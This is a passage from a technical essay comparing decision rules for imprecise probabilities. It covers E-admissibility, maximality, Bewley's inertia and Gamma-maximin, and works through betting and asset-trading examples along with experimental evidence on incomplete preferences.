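The theorem also needs a credal set without gaps. Suppose two experts put p at 0.25 and 0.75, and the person may take f, g, any mixture of them, or a sure 0.6. If the credal set contains only the experts' two functions, the sure 0.6 is not E-admissible, because g is worth 0.75 under the first and f is worth 0.75 under the second. It is still maximal, because no mixture of f and g is worth more than 0.6 under both. Filling in the gap between the experts makes the sure payment E-admissible, because it is best at p = 0.5. Taking the convex hull can therefore add E-admissible acts, though it leaves the maximal acts unchanged.

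Some recent work on E-admissibility allows gaps in the set of probabilities. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) starts from reports of which acts a person rejects from a menu and works out which probability functions are compatible with them. If someone rejects a sure 0.6 when f and g are also available, then p must be below 0.4 or above 0.6. No collection of pairwise comparisons between acts could express this gap, because the probability functions that agree with such comparisons always form a convex set.

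### Levi's argument for E-admissibility

Walley considered it reasonable to treat mixtures as available, in which case the two rules would differ little. Levi replies that such availability is "the exception rather than the rule". He adds that if every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two acts. His own argument for E-admissibility therefore does not depend on mixtures being available.

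In the first of two examples, one bet gains $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second bet gains $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true, and the person may decline both. Utility equals money, and the hypothesis may have any probability from 0 to 1. The expected gains of the two bets always add up to $10, so at least one bet has an expected gain of $5 or more, and declining is never best. In the second example, each bet's gain is $45 and its loss is $55. The expected gains then add up to −$10, and declining is best whenever the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55.

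E-admissibility forbids declining in the first example but permits it in the second. Maximality permits all three acts in both examples because every pair of acts is incomparable. Levi objects that maximality ignores a difference in the payoffs that should matter.

This objection looks stronger because the bounds are wide. If the bounds were 0.46 and 0.54, each bet in the first example would be worth at least $1, so maximality would exclude declining. Each bet in the second would have an expected loss of at least $1, so declining would be the only maximal act. Maximality fails to distinguish the examples when the interval includes both 0.45 and 0.55, the probabilities at which the bets break even with declining.

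The examples rest on the principle that a person should not choose an act that no permissible function makes best. Levi compares this to belief, where a person should not judge a proposition true after ruling it out as a possibility. The comparison will persuade those who already think an act must be best by some standard to be worth choosing. Act h has a different merit, because its largest shortfall from the best of the three acts is 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.35, while f and g can each fall short by 0.5. E-admissibility requires an act to come first under at least one permissible function, so doing tolerably well under all of them does not count in h's favor.

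### Bradley's consistency condition

Bradley defends maximality with a condition called *union consistency*, which Sen called gamma. If an act is permissible on each of two menus, it must also be permissible on the combined menu. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and steak over chicken, should be able to choose steak when all three are available.

Maximality satisfies this condition, because if no act on either menu is preferred to h, then no act on the combined menu is. E-admissibility violates it, because it permits h against f alone and against g alone but forbids h when both are present.

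Levi accepts the violation. The permission to choose h over f depends on probabilities of 0.4 or less, and the permission to choose it over g depends on probabilities of 0.6 or more. No single probability function makes h the best of the three, so Levi sees no reason to combine the permissions. On this view, union consistency is a reasonable demand on people who can rank all their options, but not on people whose probabilities are indeterminate.

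The objection from mixing seems to support Levi, but it gives no reason to abandon union consistency. Adding g to a menu of f and h makes a new hedge possible, a coin toss between f and g, which is better than h. If the person can toss coins, the toss belongs on the menu. It is not a mixture of f and h, or of g and h, so it appears on neither of the smaller menus, even after they are expanded to include all their own mixtures. The full menu is therefore not the two smaller menus combined, and excluding h from it does not violate union consistency. Maximality also excludes h from the full menu. If the person cannot toss coins, union consistency does apply, but the toss is unavailable. The case for abandoning union consistency therefore has to rest on Levi's principle that an act must be best under some function.

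Levi's full theory first rules out acts that are not E-admissible, then chooses among the rest by their security, which Bradley interprets as Gamma-maximin. Given only f and h, a person following this procedure takes h, because both are E-admissible and h has the higher lower expectation. If g is added, h is no longer E-admissible. Since f and g are equally secure, the person may now take f, which they rejected before g was added. Bradley counts this kind of reversal as a fault in addition to the violation of union consistency, which remains in the combined procedure.

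Bradley concludes that being maximal is necessary for an act to be a rational choice, but not sufficient. Suppose a coin of completely unknown bias will be tossed ten times. One bet pays 1 if the first toss lands heads. The other pays 1 if all ten land heads, plus 0.01 whatever happens. The second is a poor bet for almost any bias, but it pays 0.01 more than the first if the coin always lands tails or always lands heads. It is therefore maximal, and also E-admissible, so Levi's rule doesn't exclude it either. Slightly tighter bounds do. If the chance of heads is known to be between 0.02 and 0.99, the first bet is unanimously preferred.

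### Thornley's nowhere-optimal acts

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026) presents a more extreme version of the three-act case. A person can save 100 lives if some proposition is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. The credal set includes functions that give the proposition a probability below 0.01 and others that give it one above 0.99. All three acts are maximal, but Thornley thinks it would be wrong to save just the one life when only the consequences matter. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the other two acts saves 50 lives in expectation under every function.

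The example needs very wide bounds. If the lower bound were 0.02, the first act would save at least two lives in expectation, and maximality would exclude the sure option without a coin toss. Thornley notes that narrower bounds produce the same structure if the sure payoff is larger, as in the example from Schervish and colleagues.

The essay appeared on 17 August 2026, during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online event about whether people can compare their actions when the long-run effects are so uncertain. Thornley calls an act *nowhere-optimal* if it is best under no function in the credal set. For every nowhere-optimal act, some mixed act is unanimously preferred to it. This is the same result as Walley's, and Thornley credits it to a 1984 paper by David Pearce. But if an act is the only best one under some function in the set, no other act, mixed or not, is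 unanimously preferred to it. Thornley therefore proposes that people avoid nowhere-optimal acts and choose an act that is the only best one under at least one function.

A person can find such an act by picking a single probability function, such as the one they would give if forced to state exact probabilities, and maximizing expected utility under it. If several acts tie, a slight change to the function should separate them. Thornley concludes that people with credal sets are almost back to following a single probability function. A commenter objected that such people could use one function today and another tomorrow, and Thornley agreed that the conclusion might have been overstated.

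Identifying nowhere-optimal acts is harder. Thornley first suggested comparing an act with slight variants of it. A $5 donation would be nowhere-optimal if no function made it better than both $4.99 and $5.01. Another commenter pointed out that the donation could tie with its neighbours and still be joint best, and Thornley conceded that the test fails. In the three-act example, for instance, a sure payment of 0.5 is never the only best act, but it ties with f and g at p = 0.5, and no mixture of f and g is unanimously preferred to it. The remaining question is whether reflection on the evidence could lead a person to judge the act best or joint best, which Thornley admits is much harder to answer.

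### Choosing without a random device

Mixtures matter to the verdict on h only if the person has some reason to care about them. Bradley sees no reason to reject an act on one menu because it would fail on a larger one. Thornley disagrees, and imagines a person choosing between A and B who remembers once finding a third option, C, that was better than B but not better than A. The person has forgotten what C was, but Thornley's intuition is that choosing B would still be wrong.

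A commenter shared the intuition but doubted that an option nobody can choose should count. The doubt seems right about h. If the person has no random device, ruling out h leaves only f and g, and neither is preferred to h. In expectation, f is worse than h by 0.15 if p is 0.25, and g is worse by the same amount if p is 0.75. The person can't use the toss to avoid these risks. Thornley uses mixed acts only to rule options out and does not recommend choosing them, so it is hard to avoid a gap between the argument, which relies on the toss, and the advice, which leaves only f and g.

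Few people lack a random device. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that a friend can make the choice, provided that it is unrelated to the state of the world. But Zollman finds it hard to justify a strict preference for randomizing outside special cases, such as a forgetful driver who cannot tell two turnings apart. Under Gamma-maximin, a person values the toss at 0.5 and h at 0.4. Once the coin lands and the person holds f, which has a lower expectation of only 0.25, they wish they had chosen h. Before looking at the coin, they would rather not know the result.

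Maximality produces a milder form of this problem. A person who holds f after the toss does not prefer h, because the two are incomparable. But the person no longer has the preference they had for the toss over h, and they knew beforehand that they would lose it whichever way the coin landed. Jesse Clifton, a judge of the essay competition, raised this objection in reply to Thornley. Clifton thinks nobody should have to prefer a mixture of two acts to a third act when they prefer neither of the two to the third, but has no alternative to unanimous preference that avoids this result.

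Thornley points out that unanimous preference has an even stranger consequence. Suppose one bet gains 10 if the event happens and loses 8 if it does not, and another reverses those payoffs. With p anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, neither is preferred to h. A third act pays 0.3 for certain, which is worse than h. Suppose a device selects the sure 0.3 with an 80% chance and each bet with a 10% chance. The two bets' payoffs average 1 whether or not the event happens, so the device is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44 under every probability function. It is therefore unanimously preferred to h, even though it will probably select an act that is worse than h.

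One suggestion in the discussion was to enlarge the credal set until the preference for the toss disappears, by adding functions in which the coin and the event are related. For example, the event might have probability 0.25 if the coin lands heads, when the person holds f, and 0.75 if it lands tails, when the person holds g. The toss is then worth only 0.25, and h is maximal again. Thornley replies that there is no evidence of such a connection between an ordinary coin and the event. This is a serious problem for the suggestion, because a credal set is supposed to describe what the evidence leaves open, and here the person would be adding functions just to obtain a particular verdict.

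### Clifton's reply

Thornley's essay won the competition. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026), which announced the win, includes Clifton's assessment. Clifton accepts that the argument could rule out many acts in theory, but calls being uniquely best under some function "a very thin form of support". For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be the best act under one function and terrible under another, where the best act is to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such support override other plausible moral views.

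In the discussion under the essay, Clifton imagines an act that common-sense morality strongly favours but that is nowhere-optimal. Two alternatives are each uniquely best under one function and terrible under another, and common-sense morality gives little support to either. Clifton thinks the first act should at least be permissible. Thornley agrees that it could be permissible once other moral considerations are included, and claims only that it fails as a way of doing the most good.

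An act may be best under only a small part of the credal set, and Jansen and colleagues offer ways of measuring how large that part is. A sure payment of 0.51, for instance, is best only when p is between 0.49 and 0.51, a small part of the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. Clifton's worry is about how badly an act does in the rest of the set, which can be a problem even when the act is best over a large part of it. Bet f is best over half the interval, but at p = 0.25 it is worth 0.25 while g is worth 0.75.

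Clifton's reply weakens the inference that an act should be chosen because it is best under some probability function. This objection applies to E-admissibility as much as to Thornley's proposal. A person who takes f because it is best at p = 0.75 still has to explain why that probability should count for more than 0.25, where f is worth less than the sure payment. The reply does not show that h is a better choice than f, since h is not best under any function in the set.

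## A tie at the edge of the set

The sure payment of 0.4 tied with bet f at p = 0.4, which was well inside the interval from 0.25 to 0.75. If the lower bound is exactly 0.4, the tie is at the edge of the credal set, and the verdict depends on whether the set includes 0.4.

### Open and closed credal sets

Schervish and colleagues let p take any value above 0.4, up to and including 0.75. Bet f is worth p, so every function in the set values it above the sure payment of 0.4, and it is unanimously preferred. If the set also includes p = 0.4, the two acts tie there, so strict preference is no longer unanimous and the sure payment becomes maximal. Raising the bet's payoff by any amount would restore the preference.

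A closed set includes all of its boundary and an open set includes none, so the set that leaves out 0.4 but includes 0.75 is neither. Such sets arise naturally from strict judgements. Someone who thinks the event more probable than drawing a red ball from an urn with exactly 40% red balls has ruled out 0.4 but nothing above it. *Evenly Convex Credal Sets* (Cozman, 2017) develops a theory that allows strict and non-strict judgements together, such as a probability above 1/2 and at most 2/3. *Exposing some points of interest about non-exposed points of desirability* (Van Camp and Seidenfeld, 2022) describes a person who accepts exactly those bets on a coin that gain on heads and do not lose on tails. The matching credal set contains every probability of heads except 0, because at 0 a free ticket on heads would be worth nothing.

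As p falls towards 0.4, the bet's advantage over the sure payment shrinks towards 0, so the lower expectation of the difference is 0 whether or not the set includes 0.4. Troffaes requires this lower expectation to be above 0, which is equivalent to strict unanimity only because he works with closed sets. Gamma-maximin doesn't distinguish the two cases either. It values both the bet and the sure payment at 0.4, so it permits the sure payment even when the bet is worth more under every function in the set.

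### Strict, weak and Walley's versions

Schervish and colleagues, Cozman, and Bewley use the strict test, which requires one act to be better than another under every function. Bradley uses a weak test, which requires an act to be at least as good under every function and better under at least one. Bet f ties at 0.4 and is better everywhere else in the set, so it passes the weak test whether or not the set includes 0.4. Adding or removing boundary points in this way never changes the result of the weak test, because expected utility changes continuously with the probabilities. An act that is at least as good everywhere inside the set is also at least as good on its boundary, and an act that is better at a boundary point is also better at nearby points.

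The weak test gives the more sensible answer here. The sure payment is never worth more than the bet and can be worth 0.35 less, so a person gives up nothing in expectation by ruling it out. But if the person starts with p in [0.4, 0.75] and then learns that p is exactly 0.4, the weak test permits the sure payment it had excluded, because the acts tie under the only remaining probability function. Troffaes's point in favour of maximality is that shrinking the credal set never readmits an excluded act, which is therefore true of the strict test but not of the weak one.

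Walley's version counts one act as better than another if the lower expectation of the difference is above 0, or if the act does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Troffaes first removes acts that fail the state-by-state comparison, then compares expectations among the rest, and reaches the same maximal acts on any finite menu. Neither condition makes bet f better than the sure payment when the set includes 0.4, because the lower expectation of the difference is 0 and the bet pays less if the event does not happen.

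The condition on states matters when some event may have probability 0. Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory* describes a person who gives an event probability 1 and can pay 1 for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The buyer can only break even or lose, yet the expected gain is 0, the same as for not buying. The strict and weak tests both permit the purchase because the two acts tie under the only probability function in the set, but Walley's version forbids it.

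Preferences that break ties in this way can go beyond what a credal set produces by strict unanimity. Van Camp and Seidenfeld imagine a person who treats a coin as fair but prefers an even-money bet on heads to no bet. To justify that preference, every probability function in the set would have to give heads a probability above 1/2. But the person also accepts a bet on tails at any odds better than even, which requires every function to give heads a probability of at most 1/2, so no function can meet both requirements.

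### Ten heads in a row

With f and the sure payment, a small change in the stakes would move the tie off the edge. A simpler version of Bradley's ten-toss example, without the extra 0.01, compares a bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads with one that pays £1 if the next ten all do. These bets tie at probabilities of 0 and 1, and no bound can lie beyond those values. Let θ be the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads on each toss, and let utility equal the payoff in pounds.

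If the coin's bias toward heads is θ, the single-toss bet is worth θ and the ten-toss bet is worth θ¹⁰. At θ = 0.5 these are 0.5 and about 0.001. The gap is widest near θ = 0.77, where the single-toss bet is worth about 0.70 more. The bets tie only if the coin always lands tails, when both are worth 0, or always lands heads, when both are worth 1. With every bias from 0 to 1 allowed, these two ties prevent a strict preference for the single-toss bet, so the ten-toss bet is maximal.

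Bradley thinks a decision rule should exclude the ten-toss bet, and the weak test does. Walley's version also excludes it, because a run of ten heads starts with a head, so the single-toss bet pays whenever the ten-toss bet does. E-admissibility alone doesn't exclude the ten-toss bet, because the bet ties for best at both ends of the set, and Bradley adds the weak test to fix this. Rules that use only lower and upper expectations can't distinguish the two bets, because both have a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1.

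The formula θ¹⁰ treats the tosses as independent, which is correct only given the bias. Suppose the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, but a head is evidence for the higher bias and raises the probability of a second head to 0.68. The probability of ten heads is about 0.054, roughly 55 times the probability for a coin known to be fair. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, the probability of heads on all ten tosses is 0.5, the same as for a single toss.

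A definite probability for the next toss is therefore not enough to compare the bets. The comparison depends on the bounds on the bias. It is still sufficient to check each possible bias, without checking mixtures of them.

Now suppose the ten-toss bet pays £1.01. It is worth more than the single-toss bet when 1.01θ¹⁰ is greater than θ, that is, when θ is above about 0.9989. If θ can be anything up to 1, the bets are incomparable on all three versions. The ten-toss bet is worth a penny more at θ = 1, and Walley's condition on states no longer applies, because the ten-toss bet pays more if all ten tosses land heads.

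Lowering the upper bound from 1 to 0.998 puts the single toss ahead at every bias except 0, where the bets still tie. That is enough for the weak test. The strict test and Walley's version also need a lower bound above 0, and 0.001 is high enough.

| Prize for ten heads | Bounds on the bias | Strict | Weak | Walley's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 0 to 1 | Incomparable | Single toss preferred | Single toss preferred |
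| £1.01 | 0 to 1 | Incomparable | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| £1.01 | 0 to 0.998 | Incomparable | Single toss preferred | Incomparable |
| £1.01 | 0.001 to 0.998 | Single toss preferred | Single toss preferred | Single toss preferred |

Seeing the coin land once on each side removes the ties at 0 and 1 by ruling out those biases. Every bias strictly between 0 and 1 remains, and the strict test then prefers the single toss to the £1 bet on ten heads. It still doesn't prefer the single toss to the £1.01 bet, because one head and one tail are compatible with a bias of 0.999, at which the £1.01 bet has the higher expected value. The weak test doesn't either, because it helps only with exact ties.

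### A missing point in a three-state set

Schervish and colleagues give a three-state example in which a single boundary point affects E-admissibility but not maximality. A person can choose a sure 0.2, a bet that pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise, or an act g that pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the sure payment is worth 0.2, the bet is worth p₁, and g is worth 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂.

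The credal set is a triangle with part of one edge missing. Its corners are (1/3, 0, 2/3), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and p₂ = 2p₁ along the edge joining the last two. The set includes this edge where p₁ is above 0.2 and leaves it out where p₁ is 0.2 or less. The missing part ends at the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). (The paper once prints this point as (0.2, 0.2, 0.4), which adds up to only 0.8. The caption to its figure has the correct coordinates, and the formulas for the three acts confirm them.)

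| Probabilities | In the set? | Sure 0.2 | Bet on first state | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.19, 0.71) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Since p₂ is never more than 2p₁, g is never worth more than the sure 0.2, and it equals 0.2 only on the edge, where p₂ = 2p₁. At every edge point in the set, the bet is worth more than both. So g is neither best nor tied for best under any function in the set, and E-admissibility forbids it. If the person adds the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all three acts tie there, and E-admissibility permits g.

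Maximality permits g in both cases. The sure payment ties with g at (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), so it is not strictly better throughout, and the bet is worse than g at (0.1, 0.19, 0.71). No mixture of the two is strictly better throughout either. When p₁ = 0.1, a mixture that gives the bet any positive weight w is worth 0.2 − 0.1w, while the value of g approaches 0.2 as p₂ approaches 0.2. Walley's theorem, that the two rules agree once mixtures are available, therefore fails for this set.

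Adding the point cannot change any strict preference. Suppose x is strictly better than y throughout the original set. The expected difference, x minus y, is then positive on the part of the edge that the set includes. At the other end it is at least zero, because it is positive at points of the set arbitrarily close by. The difference changes at a constant rate along the edge, so at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) it is a weighted average of a positive number and one that is at least zero. That average is positive, so x is better there too.

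The example depends on the strict test. The sure 0.2 is at least as good as g at every point in the set and better at most of them, so Bradley's weak test excludes g with or without the extra point. That seems right, because g never does better than the sure payment and can be worth 0.8 less than the bet.

### Which differences pairwise comparisons detect

By Cozman's theorem, two credal sets give the same strict preferences exactly when they have the same *evenly convex hull*. The functions under which x − y has a positive expectation form an open half-space, and a strict preference for x over y means that the whole set lies inside it. Strict preferences therefore determine only the intersection of all the open half-spaces that contain the set, which is its evenly convex hull.

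For a single event, this is enough to determine an interval completely, including whether each endpoint belongs to it, but it may not be enough when there are three or more states. In the enlarged triangle, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is an extreme point, but no straight line touches the set only there, so no comparison between two acts can single it out. Van Camp and Seidenfeld call such points *non-exposed*.

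| Change to the credal set | Weak test | Strict test | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on p falls from 0.41 to 0.39 | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| 0.4 joins the values of p from above 0.4 to 0.75 | No change | Can change | Can change |
| (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) joins the three-state set | No change | No change | Can change |
| Mixtures fill a gap in the set | No change | No change | Can change |

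Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, prove that E-admissibility distinguishes any two different sets of probabilities, and show how to construct a menu that tests whether a given probability function is in the set. For (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), the menu contains a sure 0.2 and three bets, one on each state, that pay 1, 0.5 and 0.5 respectively. Under that function, all four acts have an expected value of 0.2. Any other function gives at least one state a higher probability, which makes the bet on that state worth more than 0.2. E-admissibility therefore permits the sure payment only if (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) is in the set.

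The same method can detect a judgement that two events are independent. Suppose one expert gives the coin a bias of 0.2, another 0.8, and both treat the tosses as independent. Adding mixtures of their opinions changes no pairwise preference, but under the mixtures the first toss is evidence about the second. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that convex sets can therefore make information about one event valuable for a decision that depends only on the other.

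Seidenfeld concludes that anyone trying to learn a person's credal set should offer menus of several acts as well as pairs. This is a good reason to use E-admissibility to measure opinions, but a weaker reason to follow it when choosing. If a rule is sensitive to every probability function in the set, whether an act is permissible can depend on a single function, and evidence will rarely settle whether (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) belongs in the set when the set already contains functions arbitrarily close to it.

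## Trading an asset when no price settles the matter

The break-even probability of a trade depends on its price, so maximality can fail to settle whether to trade over a whole range of prices. Suppose an asset pays 100 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, utility equals money, and the event's probability, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Buying the asset at price x has an expected gain of 100p − x, which runs from 40 − x to 60 − x over the credal set. Buying is therefore unanimously preferred to not trading only if the price is below 40. Selling brings in x but loses 100 if the event happens, so its expected gain is x − 100p, and it is unanimously preferred to not trading only if the price is above 60. At any price in between, not trading is incomparable both with buying and with selling. Under the strict test, the same is true at 40 and 60, because the expected gain from either trade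 is zero at one end of the probability interval.

| Bounds on p | Buying preferred | No preferred trade | Selling preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Below 40 | 40 to 60 | Above 60 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | Below 45 | 45 to 60 | Above 60 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | Below 45 | 45 to 55 | Above 55 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | Below 49 | 49 to 51 | Above 51 |
| Exactly 0.50 | Below 50 | 50 only (indifferent) | Above 50 |

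The lower bound sets the highest buying price, and the upper bound sets the lowest selling price. The undecided range between these prices is always 100 times as wide as the interval, so the interval's width determines the size of that range, though it is a poor guide to any single comparison.

A fair coin toss between buying and selling at 50 is worth exactly 0 whatever p is, the same as not trading. The toss therefore does not rule out abstaining, although a coin toss did rule out the sure payment of 0.4 in the three-act example.

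### Bewley's axioms and theorem

Bewley derives such a range from conditions on preferences in his Knightian decision theory, which he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002. The theory is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley keeps the usual axioms of expected utility except the one that requires a person to rank every pair of acts.

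He keeps several familiar axioms. Preferences are transitive, and a person prefers an act that gives a better result in every state. The person can rank any two sure results, and any two lotteries with known chances, so hesitation can come only from the probabilities of the states. A strict preference still holds after any small enough change in the acts. The last axiom, *independence*, concerns a device that yields f with some known chance and a third act h otherwise. Anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer this device to one that yields g in place of f.

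Bewley's representation theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they match unanimous preference across some closed, convex set of probability functions, with a single utility function. The set is unique, so an observer could in principle recover it from the person's preferences. For a single event, the person's highest buying price and lowest selling price are enough to do this.

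The probabilities can be derived from a person's preferences about trades in the asset. A trade can be written as a pair (a, b), where a is the gain if the event happens and b is the gain if it does not. Buying at 40 is (60, −40) and selling at 60 is (−40, 60). Independence implies that a person who prefers each of two trades to doing nothing also prefers their sum, and any positive multiple of either, to doing nothing. The trades the person prefers to doing nothing therefore fill a wedge, with one edge through (60, −40) and the other through (−40, 60). On the first edge 0.4a + 0.6b = 0, and on the second 0.6a + 0.4b = 0. These sums are the trade's expected gains at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, and a trade is inside the wedge when both are positive. With more states the wedge becomes a cone, but its boundary still determines the probability functions.

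The set is closed because of the axiom about small changes. Suppose p could take any value above 0.4 but not 0.4 itself. The person would then prefer buying at exactly 40 but not at any higher price, which the axiom forbids.

### What inertia adds

At a price of 50, maximality permits buying, selling and not trading. Bewley's inertia assumption narrows these options by having the person keep the status quo unless some alternative is preferred to it under every probability in the set. According to a published summary, the central problem of *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002) is to make this assumption precise and defend its rationality, and Bewley offers three versions of the assumption. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains it as a way to prevent the inconsistent series of choices that incomplete preferences would otherwise allow.

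Inertia makes behaviour depend on what the person already has. Someone who bought the asset at 38 keeps it until the price rises above 60. Someone with the same credal set who never bought it does not trade at any price from 40 to 60. With a single probability of 0.5, both would want to own the asset at 45 and neither would at 55.

Inertia also makes what a person must do depend more on the bounds. Suppose the price is 41 and the lower bound rises from 0.40 to 0.42. Under maximality alone, buying goes from permissible to required, whereas under inertia, a person without the asset goes from having to abstain to having to buy.

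The axioms do not determine what counts as the status quo, and it can be unclear. If a standing order will buy the asset at 50 tomorrow unless the person cancels it, the status quo might be owning nothing, as today, or letting the order run. Following inertia means cancelling the order in the first case and leaving it in place in the second, although the payoffs and the evidence are the same. This is a weakness if inertia is supposed to be a requirement of rationality, but less of one if it is only a way of choosing among the acts that maximality permits.

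Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, use Bewley's preferences to model a whole market, but two traders are enough to show how uncertainty can stop trade. Suppose the first trader owns the asset and has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, while the second has bounds of 0.5 and 0.7. The first prefers to sell only above 60 and the second prefers to buy only below 50, so under inertia they do not trade. Two people with single probabilities at the midpoints, 0.5 and 0.6, would both gain from a trade at any price between 50 and 60. The traders with bounds will trade only if their intervals don't overlap. For example, if the second trader's lower bound rises to 0.65, any price between 60 and 65 suits both.

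Someone may refuse to trade over a wide range of prices because they are averse to uncertainty, even if the evidence isn't thin. Bewley (2011), in *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, defines a standardized degree of uncertainty aversion, and each degree corresponds to a set of prior distributions in a regression model, so the bounds partly reflect the person's attitude. An observer who sees someone refuse to trade at any price from 40 to 60 can't tell how much of the refusal comes from attitude and how much from evidence.

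### Completing the ranking with the lowest expectation

Inertia determines what the person does but leaves their preferences incomplete. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, instead give the person two preference relations. The first covers choices that the person could convince others are right. It need not rank every pair of acts, and it satisfies axioms much like Bewley's, so it is unanimous preference over a credal set, in the weak form that allows ties. The second covers choices that nobody could convince the person are wrong. It must rank every pair, because the person eventually has to decide.

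Two conditions connect the relations. *Consistency* requires the second relation to respect every ranking in the first. *Caution* requires the second relation to rank a certain act at least as high as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain act is unanimously at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given their other axioms, these conditions hold exactly when the second relation ranks acts by their lowest expectation over the same credal set, as Gamma-maximin does.

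The asset example shows why. Owning the asset is better than any sure amount below 40 under every function in the set, so by consistency the person ranks the asset at least as high. If the sure amount is above 40, the asset is worse at p = 0.4, so by caution the person ranks the money at least as high. Only 40, the asset's lowest expectation, can therefore be exactly as good as the asset.

When the price is inside the range, this completion always selects the certain option. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.6, a person with cash does not buy the asset at 45, and a person who owns it sells at that price. Someone who has promised to pay 100 if the event happens would pay up to 60 to be released from the promise. The table compares the rules at a price of 45 with the same bounds.

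| Rule | Person with 45 in cash | Person who owns the asset |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | May buy or keep the cash | May sell or keep the asset |
| Maximality with inertia | Keeps the cash | Keeps the asset |
| Lowest expectation | Keeps the cash | Sells |
| Single probability of 0.5 | Buys | Keeps the asset |

The first column can't separate inertia from the lowest expectation, since both lead to no purchase. Only the owner's choice does.

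The second relation violates full independence. Buying at 50 and selling at 50 each have a lowest expectation of −10, but a fair toss between them is worth 0 because the two trades hedge each other. Gilboa and colleagues consider this acceptable, because someone who ranks two opposite bets equally only for lack of a reason to favour one needn't be embarrassed to prefer a mixture that removes the uncertainty.

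Gilboa and colleagues also concede that caution is demanding and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case. Without caution, the second relation can use a smaller set of probabilities than the first. If the smaller set runs from 0.45 to 0.55, an owner would sell only above 45, and if it contains only 0.5, the owner would sell only above 50. The person has to choose this smaller set. Gilboa and colleagues admit that even the larger set involves a subjective judgement about what counts as hard evidence, much like the choice of a significance level in statistics.

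### Telling incomparability from indifference

A person who declines to trade at 50 might be indifferent, find the options incomparable, or simply dislike ambiguity. Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that comparing choices from different menus can help identify the reason. One such test is to sweeten the offer slightly. If a second seller offers the asset at 49, someone who was indifferent between buying at 50 and not trading should now buy, while someone with bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 may still decline.

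Indifference is common enough that experimenters need to rule it out. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 laboratory subjects could choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function, typically with more than three non-trivial indifferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some subjects could defer a choice. Most of those who did departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating, and a model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a complete ranking did.

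The experiment in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) concerns probabilities directly, unlike the two earlier results. Subjects chose between drawing from an urn with a known mix of red and black balls and drawing from one with an unknown mix. They won €15 if the ball was their chosen colour. The known chance of winning varied much as a price might, falling from 100% to 0% in 21 steps. At each step, subjects could instead choose "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then pick the urn.

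Someone with a single probability for the unknown urn should be indifferent in at most one row. Gamma-maximin leads to the same prediction, because under it the random device is worth the average of the two urns' values and so can be best only when they tie. But someone with a credal set from 0.33 to 0.47 finds the urns incomparable when the known chance is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, and may let the device choose in all three rows.

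Of 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 who had made dominated choices in the first or last row. Among the remaining 35, 48% chose the random device at least twice, usually in consecutive rows. True indifference can't explain choosing it more than once, because someone who prefers a higher chance of €15 can't be indifferent between the unknown urn and two different known chances. The sample is small, but including all 55 participants gave similar results.

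Cettolin and Riedl then tested other explanations. When they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, 90% of the 40 subjects they analysed chose the device at most once, so simple mistakes are an unlikely cause. In another version they raised the unknown urn's prize to €20, which for a risk-neutral person shifts the incomparable range from 0.33–0.47 to 0.44–0.63. Subjects used the device more often when the known chance was 0.55 or 0.60. They also used it more often overall, as a credal set predicts, but the difference (an average of 2.6 times compared with 2.1) was not statistically significant.

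The puzzling pattern could still have come from a wish to randomize. In some models of ambiguity aversion, a person ranks every pair of acts but may prefer a mixture of the two urns to either one. The published article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), adds a task that separates this preference from incompleteness. Among subjects with the pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. If about half of all subjects show the pattern, only about a quarter of all subjects are clear cases of incompleteness.

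### Letting people answer "I don't know"

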